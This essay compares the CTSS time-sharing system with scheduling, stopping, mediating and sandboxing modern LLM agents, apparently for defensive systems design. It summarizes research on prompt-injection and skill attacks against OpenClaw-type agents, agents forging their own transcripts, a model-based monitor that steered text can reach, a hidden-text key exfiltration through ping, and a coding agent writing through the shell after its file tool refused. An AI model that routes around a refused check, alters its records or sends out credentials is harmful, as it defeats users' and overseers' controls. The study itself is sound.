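Allan Scherr, a doctoral student at MIT, collected the measurements that the 1962 estimate had lacked. He added a measuring program to the supervisor of Project MAC's CTSS. Because the program ran each time the supervisor called the scheduler, it recorded exactly when each user began or stopped waiting for the machine. Between 29 December 1964 and 4 February 1965, Scherr collected 112 hours of weekday data, covering about 80,000 commands. His unit of measurement was the interaction, which consists of one period when the user thinks, types or reads output and one when the system works for that user.

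The user's part of an interaction lasted 35.2 seconds on average. The system's part needed an average of 0.88 seconds of processor time and 0.56 seconds of swapping, not counting time spent waiting for other users. Processor times varied widely, and the multilevel algorithm was designed for this situation. More than half of all interactions needed less than 0.05 seconds of processor time, and a minority of long ones produced most of the load.

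The measurements also show why CTSS could serve many more than four people. About 28 users shared it on an average weekday. They paused for about twice as long as the 1962 estimate implies, and their programs averaged 6,300 words rather than 32,000. The system used a drum for most swaps, which moved a word in 8.4 microseconds, about an eighth of the time the disk took.

A user who never had to wait for others would occupy the machine for 1.44 seconds out of every 36.6, so about 25 such users would fill it. Below that number, an additional user makes little difference to the rest. Well above it, each additional user adds about 1.44 seconds to everybody's average response time. Scherr reported that users noticed the difference between 20 and 30 users much more than between 10 and 20.

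To compare schedulers, he simulated the system with the distributions he had measured. Each simulation covered eight hours of operation, and the simulated CTSS closely reproduced the real system's response times. With 25 users, the average response times were as follows.

| Simulated system | Average response (seconds) |
|---|---|
| CTSS scheduler | 7.0 |
| Round-robin, quantum of 0.5 seconds | 10.7 |
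| Round-robin, quantum of 1 second | 7.7 |
| Round-robin, quantum of 2 seconds | 7.3 |
| Round-robin, quantum of 10 seconds | 8.1 |
| CTSS hardware, swapping during computation | 5.1 |

Corbató's group had predicted the slow result for the half-second quantum, though the drum made the effect milder. But a round-robin with a well-chosen quantum came within 0.3 seconds of the CTSS scheduler. Scherr found that that scheduler's remaining advantage came mainly from less swapping, because it gave long computations long turns. Swapping one program while another ran would have saved much more. His mathematical model, which had no priorities or quantum, accurately predicted the average response time from the number of users and their average demands.

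The multilevel scheduler did little to increase the total work the machine could do, but it had a larger effect on who waited. In the simulations, CTSS answered short requests sooner than round-robin did and long ones later, and its slowest responses were much slower. The algorithm was thus a good way to protect people doing small pieces of work from people doing large ones.

### An instruction that the clock could not stop

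All of this depends on the clock being able to interrupt any running program, but a program could prevent that and freeze the 7094 with the XEC instruction. XEC (for "execute") makes the processor carry out an instruction stored at another address. In the 7094's assembly language an asterisk stands for the current address, so `XEC *` tells the processor to execute the same `XEC *` again. Van Vleck recalls that the processor kept fetching the instruction indefinitely and could not be interrupted. The clock still reached the end of its interval, but the trap had no effect.

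A program could do this without altering the supervisor or reaching a device, so every user could lose service even while the isolation and mediation premises both held. Even a short program at the lowest priority could stop the system as soon as it got a turn, because the scheduler only ran when the supervisor had the processor.

A limit on the number of chained XEC instructions would have prevented this. The manual for a modern simulator of the machine, *IBM 7090/7094 simulator usage*, lists such a limit among the conditions that stop a simulation, but the real processor had none. The preemption premise therefore has to hold for every sequence of instructions that an untrusted program can execute. In CTSS it held for nearly all of them, and the system relied on its users not to run the exception.

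Even perfect preemption would have kept the machine available to other users but would not have protected secrecy. The 7094 could perform about 350,000 floating-point additions a second, so a program could execute some 70,000 instructions in a 200-millisecond burst. That is far more than it needs to copy a password from memory it can read, and stopping the program afterwards does not make the password secret again. A multilevel scheduler even gives such short jobs the highest priority. Secrecy in CTSS depended instead on the memory bounds and the supervisor's control of files. When that control failed in 1966 and CTSS began showing users one another's passwords, a programmer deliberately stopped the system by running `XEC *`.

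## Scheduling and stopping models and agents

A language model cannot freeze its machine the way `XEC *` froze the 7094. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and *Fast Distributed Inference Serving for Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the time for each step is highly predictable. After every step, the serving engine, the software that runs the model for many users, regains control and can switch to another request. Reading a long prompt is the slowest step, but engines can divide it into shorter ones. When other requests could run, the local server in *Superfluid* (2026) reads a prompt for at most about half a second at a time.

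Stopping the model is only part of stopping an agent, because "scheduling" covers three jobs: sharing accelerators (the chips that run models) among requests, limiting the time and resources an agent uses, and choosing the agent's next action.

### Sharing accelerators among requests

As a model processes a prompt, it computes numbers for each token that it reuses for every later token. The engine keeps these numbers, called the key-value cache or attention state, in the accelerator's memory. To pause a request, the engine must leave this state there, copy it to the computer's ordinary memory, or discard it and recompute it later. CTSS had similar options for a paused program's memory.

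Wu and colleagues built FastServe, an engine that replaced first-come, first-served processing with a multilevel queue. CTSS chose a program's starting level from its size, while FastServe predicts how long the model will take to read the prompt and produce its first token. It then picks the highest-priority queue whose quantum is at least that long, because a shorter quantum could end during this first step and waste the work. Each queue's quantum is twice that of the queue above. FastServe doesn't know the length of the answer in advance, so it moves a request down a level when the request uses up its quantum, as CTSS did with programs.

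Swap time depends on the size of the attention state. For the models that Wu and colleagues tested, the state takes up 4 × *l* × *h* × (*s* + *t*) bytes, where *l* is the number of layers, *h* is the width of each layer, and *s* and *t* are the numbers of tokens in the prompt and the answer. For OPT-175B, which has 96 layers of width 12,288, a 512-token prompt produces about 2.3 GB. Copying that between the two memories takes about 36 milliseconds, while generating a token takes about 60 milliseconds. FastServe hides most of the delay by copying one request's state while the model works on others. Scherr's simulations had shown that CTSS would have gained a lot from the same overlap.

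On two sets of real prompts with simulated arrival times, FastServe handled up to 31.4 times as many requests as vLLM, a widely used engine, at the same average latency. Much of this gain came from faster code. Compared with its own engine running first-come, first-served, the gain was 1.6 to 4 times, which better measures what the scheduling and memory management contributed.

### Agents as a series of short requests

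If each of an agent's model calls enters the queues as a new request, a long-running agent keeps returning to high priority. CTSS users could get the same advantage by deliberately having a program ask for input, but agents would get it in normal operation.

*Autellix* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two long programs and two short ones share an engine that can run two calls at once. The programs wait a total of 18 time units under first-come, first-served scheduling. An ordinary multilevel queue does not reduce this total, because new calls from the long programs keep delaying a short one. The Autellix system reduces it to 12. It keeps a table of how much model time each program has used and chooses a call's starting level from that amount. For a program that makes calls in parallel, it uses the longest chain of dependent calls instead of the sum.

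Luo and colleagues tested this on chat conversations, tool-using agents and a tree search that averaged about 160 model calls per program. On a mix of all three, Autellix achieved up to 15 times the throughput of vLLM at the same latency, but only up to 4 times that of vLLM with standard optimizations such as reusing attention state between calls. The gain over an ordinary multilevel queue was up to 5.5 times, larger than the gain over optimized vLLM, so the ordinary queue was probably worse than no priorities at all on this workload. The published version, *Agentix* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), reports a gain of 2 to 5 times over fully optimized engines.

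Autellix identifies a program by a session number that software on the user's machine attaches to each call. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype has no safeguard against users who modify this software. A user could presumably open a new session for every call and always appear to be starting a short program. CTSS was harder to deceive in this way because its supervisor took the measurements itself.

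*MARS* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that focuses on memory. When many agents share an accelerator, their attention states no longer fit in its memory, and the engine keeps discarding and recomputing them. In one test, this recomputation made up between 37 and 85 percent of all prompt processing in earlier systems. MARS limits how many agents can use the engine at once, based on the available memory, and then runs their calls through multilevel queues.

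| | CTSS (1965) | FastServe | Autellix | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level depends on | Program size | Time to first token | Model time the whole program has used | Prompt tokens left to process |
| Moves down after | Its turn of 2^*k* quanta | The queue's quantum | The queue's quantum | A set number of prompt tokens |
| Moves up after | 60 seconds without running | 300 milliseconds of waiting, by default | Waiting a set multiple of its running time | 30 seconds without running |

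Wang and colleagues tested MARS on tasks from five benchmarks, mostly in software engineering, using two models and three hardware setups. MARS completed tasks 1.59 to 7.56 times faster on average than the fastest alternative. With the full software of three real agents, including Codex, it was only 1.17 to 1.87 times faster, because much of an agent's time goes to running tools. Most of the improvement came from limiting admission. Scheduling inside the engine made MARS a further 1.33 to 1.54 times faster under heavier loads.

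Tool calls also make swapping harder than it was with CTSS users, who paused for 35 seconds on average, leaving plenty of time to move a program out. According to *Idleness is Relative* (2026), many tool calls finish within hundreds of milliseconds, often sooner than the engine could move a long context out and back. But leaving the context in place takes memory from other agents. In tests reported in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026), keeping the context in memory cut the median slowdown from 1.4 times to 1.0 but raised the slowdown at the 99th percentile from 6.6 times to 10.7.

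Attention state also grows as the model writes, so resuming an interrupted request takes more work the longer the request has run. *Queuing for Inference* (Ni and Tripathi, 2026), which cites the 1962 CTSS paper for multilevel queues, models this overhead as a fixed fraction of the service the request has already received, and uses one-tenth in its simulations. If all quanta are equal, a request that has received 15 quanta has been interrupted 15 times, which adds 0.1 × (1 + 2 + … + 15) = 12 quanta of overhead. With CTSS's doubling turns, the same request would have been interrupted only four times, after 1, 3, 7 and 15 quanta, which adds 2.6 quanta.

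In the main simulation, a scheduler with only two levels reduced the average response time by 21.7 percent compared with first-come, first-served, and one with unlimited levels reduced it by 32.2 percent. The simulated accelerator handled one request at a time, whereas real engines run many together.

### Limiting and stopping an agent

None of these schedulers stops an agent that should not be running, so somebody also has to set limits. Autellix would keep lowering the priority of an agent stuck in a loop, but its protection against starvation would eventually move the agent's calls up again.

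A step limit is the simplest kind, but it limits tokens poorly. Suppose an agent starts with a context of 10,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. Over 100 steps the model processes about 6 million tokens, because each call includes all the earlier context, though reusing attention state reduces the computation for the repeated part. A time limit needs a clock outside the agent's loop. If the runtime checks the time only between steps, a tool call that never returns will prevent the check, just as a CTSS program could have run forever without the clock trap.

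Spending limits have to cover sub-agents, which the main agent starts to do part of its work. If ten sub-agents each check that $5 remains and then start a $4 request, they spend $40. The runtime can prevent this by reserving the cost of each call from a shared budget before the call starts.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents with a checklist of 116 operating-system mechanisms and judged 65 of the mechanisms missing, including resource quotas. It describes attacks that exhaust an agent's tokens as denial of service on a system without resource limits, and adds that tokens, unlike processor time in an ordinary operating system, also cost money. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring an agent to declare its request rates and model budget before it starts, but presents a design without measurements.

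When an agent reaches a limit or its user wants it to stop, ending the conversation is not enough. A complete stop takes several steps, and their order matters because a still-active runtime can restart what the user has just killed.

1. Stop the runtime from making new model calls or tool calls, and cancel those in progress, including those of sub-agents.
2. Kill every process that the agent started on the computer. On Linux, a control group can hold a process and all its descendants, and the kernel can kill the whole group at once.
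3. Delete the agent's scheduled jobs. The system's job scheduler starts these itself, so they are not descendants of the agent and killing the group does not remove them.
4. Cancel any work that the agent started on other machines, and revoke the keys that this work uses.

Li and colleagues found at least partial support for scheduled and background jobs in all five agents they examined. Their experiments showed that a process can keep running after a reported stop. None of the five agents has a documented way to be suspended in the middle of a run, even though CTSS could suspend almost any program within about 200 milliseconds. *Superfluid* can suspend a single model request and later resume it exactly as if nothing had interrupted it.

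Cleaning up is useful even when an agent finishes normally. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) uses the term "zombie tool environments" for tool environments that continue to hold resources after their work is over. *ThunderAgent*, a serving system that manages such resources, reduced disk use by a factor of up to 4.2.

### An action that has already left

Suppose an agent sends a payment instruction to a bank, and the user presses stop a tenth of a second later. The runtime halts and the operating system kills every local process, but the bank still makes the payment. Cancelling the payment works only if the bank allows it and receives the request in time.

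Stopping at this moment can make things worse. If the runtime stops after sending the instruction but before recording the bank's reply, nothing on the user's computer shows whether the payment went through. An agent that resumes the task may pay again. Payment services can guard against this by accepting a unique number with each instruction and ignoring repeats, but the runtime has to save the number before it first sends the instruction.

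Holding the action back is a more dependable protection. Zhao and colleagues would require a person's confirmation before an agent sends an email, deploys a service or transfers funds. The agent then has to wait for an answer, and a person who has to approve many actions may stop reading them carefully. A short delay before sending is less demanding, but it works only if somebody notices the mistake in time.

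### Choosing the next action

Li and colleagues write that a model that uses earlier results to choose its next action "runs a scheduler". But a CTSS program also chose its next step, in that its instructions determined when it would compute, read a file or stop. An agent's choice to read one file before another is closer to that program's choice than to anything the supervisor did.

The roles reverse when the model's output starts other activities, because the model is then doing the scheduling. Through the model's tool calls, an agent can launch three sub-agents, leave a test running in the background and schedule a job for midnight. The CTSS supervisor made such decisions from measurements like running time and program size, without reading the users' files. A model makes them from its context, which may include a web page or an email from a stranger. Through prompt injection, that stranger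 may be able to influence what the agent runs next and how long it continues.

In MARS, the serving engine lets the agent's own software control which tools to use, when to start sub-agents and when to finish. Sub-agents do not count toward the limit on admitted tasks, so a task can grow after it is admitted. When memory runs short, MARS admits fewer new tasks and may pause individual calls, but it does not remove tasks it has already admitted.

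A runtime can take some of these decisions away from the agent by fixing the order of the main steps, capping the number of sub-agents, or rejecting jobs that would outlive the session. Each restriction makes the agent less flexible, which is a drawback when the user cannot say in advance what steps a task will need.

### How far the preemption premise carries over

The premise holds more securely for the model itself than it did in CTSS, because no model output can stop the engine from regaining control after the current step. It can also hold for everything the agent runs on the user's computer if the operating system tracks those processes and something outside the agent removes its scheduled jobs. Current coding agents do not reliably meet these conditions.

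Preempting an agent does not stop actions it has already sent to outside services, just as taking the processor from a CTSS program would not have stopped a data channel that was already running. The CTSS supervisor therefore checked each request before the channel started. Similarly, preemption is useful against an agent's payments and emails only if the runtime checks every action before it is sent.

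## Whether an agent's runtime mediates every action

User programs could reach devices only through the CTSS supervisor, so it could check each request before acting on it. The mediation premise carries over to agents if every effect an agent has on files, networks and people also passes through a check it cannot avoid. Computer security has had a standard for such checks since 1972, when a panel of specialists studied why the US Air Force could not safely let people with different security clearances share one computer.

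### The reference monitor

The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), divides a system into subjects, such as users and their programs, and objects, such as files, devices and areas of memory. A table lists what each subject may do to each object. A reference monitor checks every access a program attempts against this table. The report sets three requirements for the monitor.

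1. Always invoked: the monitor checks every access. If the system suspends checking for some program, that program becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the other two requirements itself.
2. Tamper-proof: the programs that the monitor checks cannot alter it.
3. Verifiable: the monitor is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call the first requirement complete mediation. They explain that normal users don't try improper paths to a file, so an error that opens one does not show up in normal use. Designers have to find such errors by inspecting the mechanism line by line, which is practical only if it is small. Anderson doubted the value of "tiger teams", groups that tried to break into systems, for the related reason that a team's failure to get in does not show that the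 system is secure.

Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer with a bounds register that kept each user's program inside its own memory, much as the protection registers did in CTSS. But a program had to call the supervisor to read a file, and the supervisor mostly ran with bounds checking turned off, so the check was not always invoked. If the supervisor itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) traces the problem to processors with only two modes. The supervisor needs to reach its callers' memory, and on such machines the convenient way to allow this is to let it reach everything.

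In CTSS, protected mode met the first two requirements for user programs. But the supervisor ran unchecked, so by the same reasoning all of its 24,000 or more words count as the monitor. That is about a tenth the size of GCOS III, but still a lot of code to prove correct. Saltzer and Schroeder nevertheless listed CTSS among the few complete examples of systems that explicitly controlled who could use each stored item.

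### What a model can do without its runtime

Mediation seems easier for an agent than it was for CTSS. Li and colleagues point out that a language model by itself only turns a sequence of tokens into probabilities for the next token. It has no side effects and keeps no state between runs.

On CTSS, the hardware had to catch a program's forbidden instructions, but a model doesn't issue instructions to the user's computer. If the model outputs a call to delete a file and the runtime ignores the call, the file isn't deleted.

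To mediate every action, an agent's runtime must check the effects of each call it accepts, and a single call can have hundreds. Whether the runtime checks them all depends on what the tool does next and whose permissions it uses.

### Model as user, model as processor

Two recent papers analyze agents as operating systems. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted user and the runtime as the kernel, while Li and colleagues treat the model as the processor and the agent that people already run on their computers as the operating system.

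| Part of an operating system | Model as untrusted user | Model as processor |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | No counterpart | The model and its context |
| Kernel | The runtime | The runtime and the resources it manages |
| System calls | Tools | Tool calls |
| Memory | The context | Ordinary memory of the agent's processes |
| Scheduler | Timed jobs | The model's choice of its next action |

The first mapping puts the model in CTSS's core B and the runtime in core A. Pirch and colleagues report that many agents have no boundary between the two. The code that runs the model, executes tools, manages memory and opens files often belongs to one application with one set of privileges. Pirch and colleagues also assume that an attacker can make the model output anything, so a defense counts only if it works whatever the model outputs.

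In the second mapping, the model corresponds to the 7094 itself, and the "program" is the text it reads, including web pages and tool results. Whatever the model outputs in response runs with the user's full authority. Li and colleagues call this running "at ring 0", the modern name for a processor's most privileged mode. Such an agent resembles a 7094 without protected mode.

Li and colleagues started the second mapping from the mechanisms in operating-system textbooks, which also led them to gaps that a list of known attacks would probably have missed. One such mechanism is a clock that programs cannot set. An agent may have to follow a rule such as "do not deploy before the freeze ends", but it learns the time from text. A false date in a note had no effect in 30 test runs, because the agents ran the computer's own date command. When a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it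 in all 15 runs.

For the mediation premise, the first mapping is closer to CTSS because it has an untrusted party that makes requests and a supervisor that can refuse them. The second is more useful for finding where a refusal would have to happen. Both papers conclude that the check has to be outside the model.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues tested four agents of a kind that became popular after OpenClaw's release in November 2025. These agents run on the user's own computer, connect to chat and email accounts, and accept skills, which are packages of instructions that outsiders write and that may include programs. The four were OpenClaw; IronClaw, a security-focused reimplementation; Nanobot, which deliberately has little code; and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container.

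The researchers devised 16 attacks. Eleven arrived as chat messages from somebody connected to the agent, and five came through a skill. Each test started from the same saved state of a virtual machine. A monitor in the machine's Linux kernel recorded what the agent did, so the results did not depend on the agent's own account. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

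| Agent | Attacks that applied | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 16 |
| IronClaw | 12 | 7 |
| Nanobot | 15 | 7 |
| NemoClaw | 16 | 11 |

Two attacks succeeded against all four agents. In one, an attacker obtained data that another user had given the agent. In the other, the attacker had the agent send a message to an outsider. The designers had built these agents to reply to incoming messages, but the runtime did not check who would receive their outgoing messages.

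Several checks covered only part of what they were meant to cover. IronClaw restricts the files and web addresses that a tool can use if it runs the tool directly, but not if it reaches the tool through a separate tool server. OpenClaw's security audit searches a skill's code for a dangerous kind of function call, but recognizes only one of several valid ways to write it.

The agents also did poorly on tamper-proofing. CTSS programs called the supervisor by name, and no user program could change which routine a name referred to. Agents request tools by name too, but a malicious skill may be able to point a trusted tool's name to a different program. The runtime would then approve one tool and run another. In three of the four agents, attackers could also alter the log files.

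Nanobot's small size did not make up for these weaknesses. Its core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines of code, so a person could read all of it, but seven attacks still succeeded. Pirch and colleagues note that moving functions out of the core improves security only if they lose privileges when they move.

These numbers count kinds of attack and are weak evidence of how often each would work. They also depend on the model. The main tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. When Pirch and colleagues repeated them with GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks worked against OpenClaw, but 6 of the 7 successful attacks on IronClaw still did. They conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks. The drop for OpenClaw is large, although they did not adapt the attacks to GPT-5.5.

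A refusal by the model is different from a check in the runtime. The only attack on IronClaw that stopped working was the theft of another user's secret. The runtime let GPT-5.5 retrieve the secret, and the model then redacted it in its reply.

### Coding agents and the list of 116 mechanisms

Pirch and colleagues left out coding agents because they considered those agents' environments more tightly controlled. Li and colleagues studied coding agents and found similar gaps. They sorted the 116 mechanisms on their list as follows.

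| Verdict | Number of mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Works essentially as in an operating system | 11 |
| Present, but protected only by the model's compliance or by a check that can be avoided | 26 |
| Missing | 65 |
| Exists, but works too differently for the usual reasoning to apply | 14 |

Only 4 of the 11 equivalent mechanisms are protections. All 4 act at the boundary between the agent and the computer it runs on, and none separates one part of the agent from another.

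The totals are less reliable than they look because Li and colleagues reached 84 of the verdicts by analyzing documentation and design, without a test or a cited measurement. They called a mechanism "missing" when they found no counterpart. The totals also give a missing debugger the same weight as a missing privilege boundary, so the 56 percent of mechanisms marked missing does not measure danger. The researchers report no attack success rates.

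They did test 25 mechanisms, in thirteen experiments on three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The tests confirmed 16 verdicts, made 7 more precise and changed 2 from "missing" to the weaker kind of protection in the table's second row. This is a fairly good record, but it doesn't give an error rate for the other verdicts, because Li and colleagues mainly chose mechanisms the documentation had left unclear.

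Each run started in a new container without internet access, and all three agents used the same model. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls instead of the model, which showed what the runtime would block regardless of the model's behavior. In the others, the model chose the tool calls, and these runs were usually repeated five times. Five identical results out of five are weak evidence about frequency because they are compatible with a true rate as low as 57 percent.

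#### A check in one tool

With permission prompts turned off, Gemini CLI's file tool still refused to write outside the project folder, but a shell command could write there. In five runs with the real model and no attacker, the model completed its task by writing the file through the shell every time. In four of those runs, the file tool had refused first.

Network access followed the same pattern. Claude Code and Gemini CLI have built-in tools for fetching web pages that check the address, but a shell command reached an internal server under all three agents. With the real model in control, Codex contacted the server in five of five runs and Gemini CLI in one of five. Claude Code made no contact because its model never tried, and its runtime would not have stopped the shell command.

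Handing work to a sub-agent did not reduce these permissions. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could.

#### Records that the agent can change

With prompts turned off, each of the three agents could edit its own settings file. This shows a weakness but does not establish a complete failure, because Li and colleagues did not test whether the agents would then adopt the new settings.

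Claude Code and Codex could rewrite the session transcripts that record their own actions. When resuming a session, all three agents loaded a forged entry as if the user had typed it. They ignored incorrectly formatted entries but did not check where correctly formatted ones came from. A runtime that uses the transcript to decide what the user has approved may therefore be relying on an entry the agent wrote.

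#### A monitor that is also a model

Claude Code and Codex each offer a mode in which a second model reviews proposed actions. In tests by Li and colleagues, both runtimes blocked the action whenever this monitor's reply was malformed, empty or missing. Codex's monitor approved all 30 harmless actions, and Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 that reached it.

The monitors are vulnerable through what they read. Each receives the text of the proposed action, which the agent wrote, and the monitor in Codex also receives tool results and the agent's justification. If a stranger's text has steered the agent, that text, or an argument the agent based on it, can also reach the monitor. The CTSS supervisor also read input from the user's program, but it only looked up a name, so persuasive wording could not change the result.

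Li and colleagues did not try to make a monitor approve a harmful action, so their experiments do not show how often such an attack would work. The argument here against model-based monitors is based on their design.

Most of the tools did not check whether a file had changed since the agent last read it, so an agent could have overwritten somebody else's edit. In all 99 valid runs, the model kept the edit, either by rereading the file or by appending to it. The model's behavior often made up for missing mechanisms in these experiments, but a reference monitor is supposed to work even when the program it checks behaves badly.

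### Why a rule in the prompt is not a check

If a developer wants an agent to write only inside a project folder, the simplest way is to add that rule to the standing instructions at the start of the context. Such an instruction meets none of the requirements for a reference monitor.

- It is avoidable. The runtime does not consult the sentence before writing a file. The sentence has an effect only if the model takes it into account, and the model may not.
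- It is open to tampering. The sentence reaches the model in the same context as web pages and files, and text in any of these can contradict it or claim to replace it.
- Nobody can verify it. Its effect depends on the behavior of a large neural network on every possible context, which people cannot inspect as they can a short program.

Better wording does not change any of this, but training helps somewhat. Li and colleagues give partial credit on the first test, and none on the other two, to methods that train a model to rank its developer's instructions above other text. Such methods can still be useful because they make bad tool calls rarer. Attacks on OpenClaw succeeded less often when it ran GPT-5.5, which suggests how much a model's behavior can help.

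Now suppose the developer instead adds a few lines of code to the runtime. Before each write, this code works out the file's full path and refuses the write if the path lies outside the folder, regardless of what the model outputs. If the agent cannot edit the code, the check is tamper-proof, and a person can read all of it in a few minutes. It meets all three requirements for the writes that pass through it.

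Li and colleagues apply these three tests to several defenses outside the model. A general hook, code that the runtime runs before each tool call, passes the first two. Its score on the third depends on the policy, because a policy that relies on another model is hard to verify in advance. Rules written in a formal policy language pass all three. These ratings describe what a defense can achieve if it covers every path, but the experiments with the file tool show that developers do not always install it that way.

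A check in ordinary code is not automatically protected from the agent's other code. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) reports that even advanced products for controlling agents run inside the same process as the agent. One of its examples is Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose policy engine shares a process with the agents it governs. The first CTSS had a similar weakness because its supervisor was unprotected.

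### The shell tool

Coding agents usually have a shell tool, which runs any command a person could type at the computer. This tool is the hardest case for the premise that the runtime mediates every action, because it lets one tool call start an open-ended series of actions.

Suppose an agent is fixing a program and calls for the runtime to run `make test`. The runtime receives only those two words, and their effect depends on a build file in the project, which the agent may have edited a minute earlier with its file tool. The folder check would have allowed that edit because the file is inside the project folder. The command now starts other programs, which might open files anywhere in the user's account or contact a server. None of these actions is a tool call, so the file tool's check never runs. A user asked to approve the command may not be able to foresee these actions either, because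 the approval request may show only the same two words.

Every one of these actions passes through a supervisor, the kernel of the user's computer. To open a file, for example, a program has to make a system call, and the kernel checks whether the user has permission. Because the programs run as the user, the policy permits almost everything, even though the kernel mediates every action. Zou and colleagues describe the resulting gap in optional hooks, which can inspect the parameters of a tool call but do not control what a child process of the tool goes on to do.

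CTSS also let people run arbitrary programs, but always in protected mode. A shell tool without further protection is like a CTSS supervisor that checks a command's name and then runs the command in normal mode.

One way to have the runtime mediate every action is to remove the shell and offer only narrow tools, such as one that runs the project's tests in a fixed way and another that reads a file in the project folder. The runtime can then check each argument, although the tests are programs and still need containing. But a coding agent without a shell could not use most of the software that programmers rely on. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a general trade-off in which broader tools and more powerful actions make agents more useful but also give attackers more to exploit.

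The other way is to keep the shell and restrict the processes it starts and all their descendants, regardless of the command. This is much closer to what CTSS did. Codex restricts processes this way in two of the three permission modes that Li and colleagues tested, using a sandbox that the computer's kernel enforces.

Such a sandbox can meet all three requirements for the files and connections it covers, but it has less information than the runtime. The runtime can use the user's request to determine that a command was supposed to run tests, while the kernel receives only a process's system call to open a file. Zou and colleagues note that a prompt injection inside a tool's reply is well-formed data and violates no rule about system calls. They propose connecting the two levels, so that the permissions declared for a tool call also limit the system calls of every process the call starts.

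## Sandboxes around agents

A sandbox is an environment in which the host computer restricts a program's file access, network access and resource use. It is the closest modern equivalent of CTSS's core B for the programs an agent starts.

A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for its security to hold. In CTSS these were the supervisor and the 7094 itself. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities list the equivalent parts for an agent: the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the security policy, and the reference monitor that applies the policy. They leave out the model, which they treat as a possible attacker of all these parts.

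### From process restrictions to virtual machines

The lightest sandboxes restrict an ordinary process through the kernel of the user's own computer. On Linux, a tool called bubblewrap gives the process its own view of the files and network, and a filter called seccomp can block chosen system calls. On macOS, a framework called Seatbelt does a similar job. These restrictions add very little overhead, but the process still shares a kernel with every other program on the machine. Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code, acknowledges in its deployment guide that a flaw in that kernel could let a sandboxed process escape.

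Containers, such as those made with Docker, use the same kernel features to give a group of processes its own file system, process list and network connections. They share the host's kernel, and how well they isolate the code inside them depends on their configuration. For example, code that can reach Docker's control socket can effectively take over the host.

gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. It runs as an ordinary program and handles most system calls itself. Malicious code in the sandbox would first have to exploit a flaw in gVisor, and would even then have only limited access to the host's kernel. The extra layer slows programs down, especially those that make many system calls.

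A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not directly expose the host. To reach the host, untrusted code has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, or the code that imitates disks and other devices. Firecracker, a hypervisor for small virtual machines, leaves out most of these imitated devices. It can start a machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory.

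| Sandbox | Shared with the host | Must work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel and any files the rules expose | The host kernel, the sandboxing tool and its rules |
| Container | The kernel and any mounted folders | The host kernel, the container software and its configuration |
| gVisor | A small part of the kernel and any mounted folders | gVisor and the part of the host kernel that it uses |
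| Virtual machine | The physical hardware and any mounted folders | The hypervisor, its imitated devices and the hardware |

Anthropic rates both gVisor and virtual machines as "excellent" if the user sets them up correctly. Neither is always safer, because a virtual machine with a large, carelessly written hypervisor may have more flaws than gVisor. Leaks through shared hardware are a separate problem.

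### Network proxies and credentials

File restrictions and network restrictions depend on each other, much as isolation and mediation did in CTSS. An agent with open network access can send out any secret it can read. An agent without network access can give itself access by changing the system's configuration if it can write to any file.

Sandboxes usually limit network access by removing the direct connection and leaving only a path to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards permitted requests. In 2025, a researcher showed that without this restriction, text hidden in a code file could get Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out through `ping`, which it could run without approval. The keys were part of a server name, and they left the computer when `ping` tried to look up that name. In Claude Code's current sandbox, neither `ping` nor a direct lookup like this can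 reach the network.

A proxy runs on the host and accepts input from untrusted code, so it has to withstand attack. Permitting a domain can also expose data, since an agent allowed to reach github.com, for instance, may be able to upload private data to a stranger's account there. Claude Code's proxy normally does not decrypt traffic and relies on the server name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that a program may therefore be able to name a permitted server and reach a different one.

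A proxy can also keep credentials away from the agent. In Claude Code, for example, a user can set one up so that the agent never holds the user's GitHub access token.

1. Claude Code gives sandboxed commands a meaningless placeholder instead of the token.
2. A command sends a request to GitHub that contains the placeholder.
3. The proxy checks that GitHub may receive this token, decrypts the request, and replaces the placeholder with the real token.
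4. GitHub receives a normal request and replies.

If malicious code sends the placeholder anywhere else, the recipient gets nothing useful. But the code can still do anything on GitHub that the token permits, including deleting a project.

A test at Anthropic shows the risk of keeping credentials where an agent can reach them. InfoQ (2026) reports that testers phished an employee into giving Claude Code a plausible instruction to collect cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from a legitimate user, a check for prompt injection would not have caught it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, highlights Anthropic's conclusion that nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox that never contained them.

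### How Claude Code and Codex are sandboxed

Claude Code's built-in sandbox was off by default as of October 2026. Once a user turns it on, shell commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. They can still read almost every file on the computer, including those that contain credentials, because Claude Code has no built-in list of secrets to hide.

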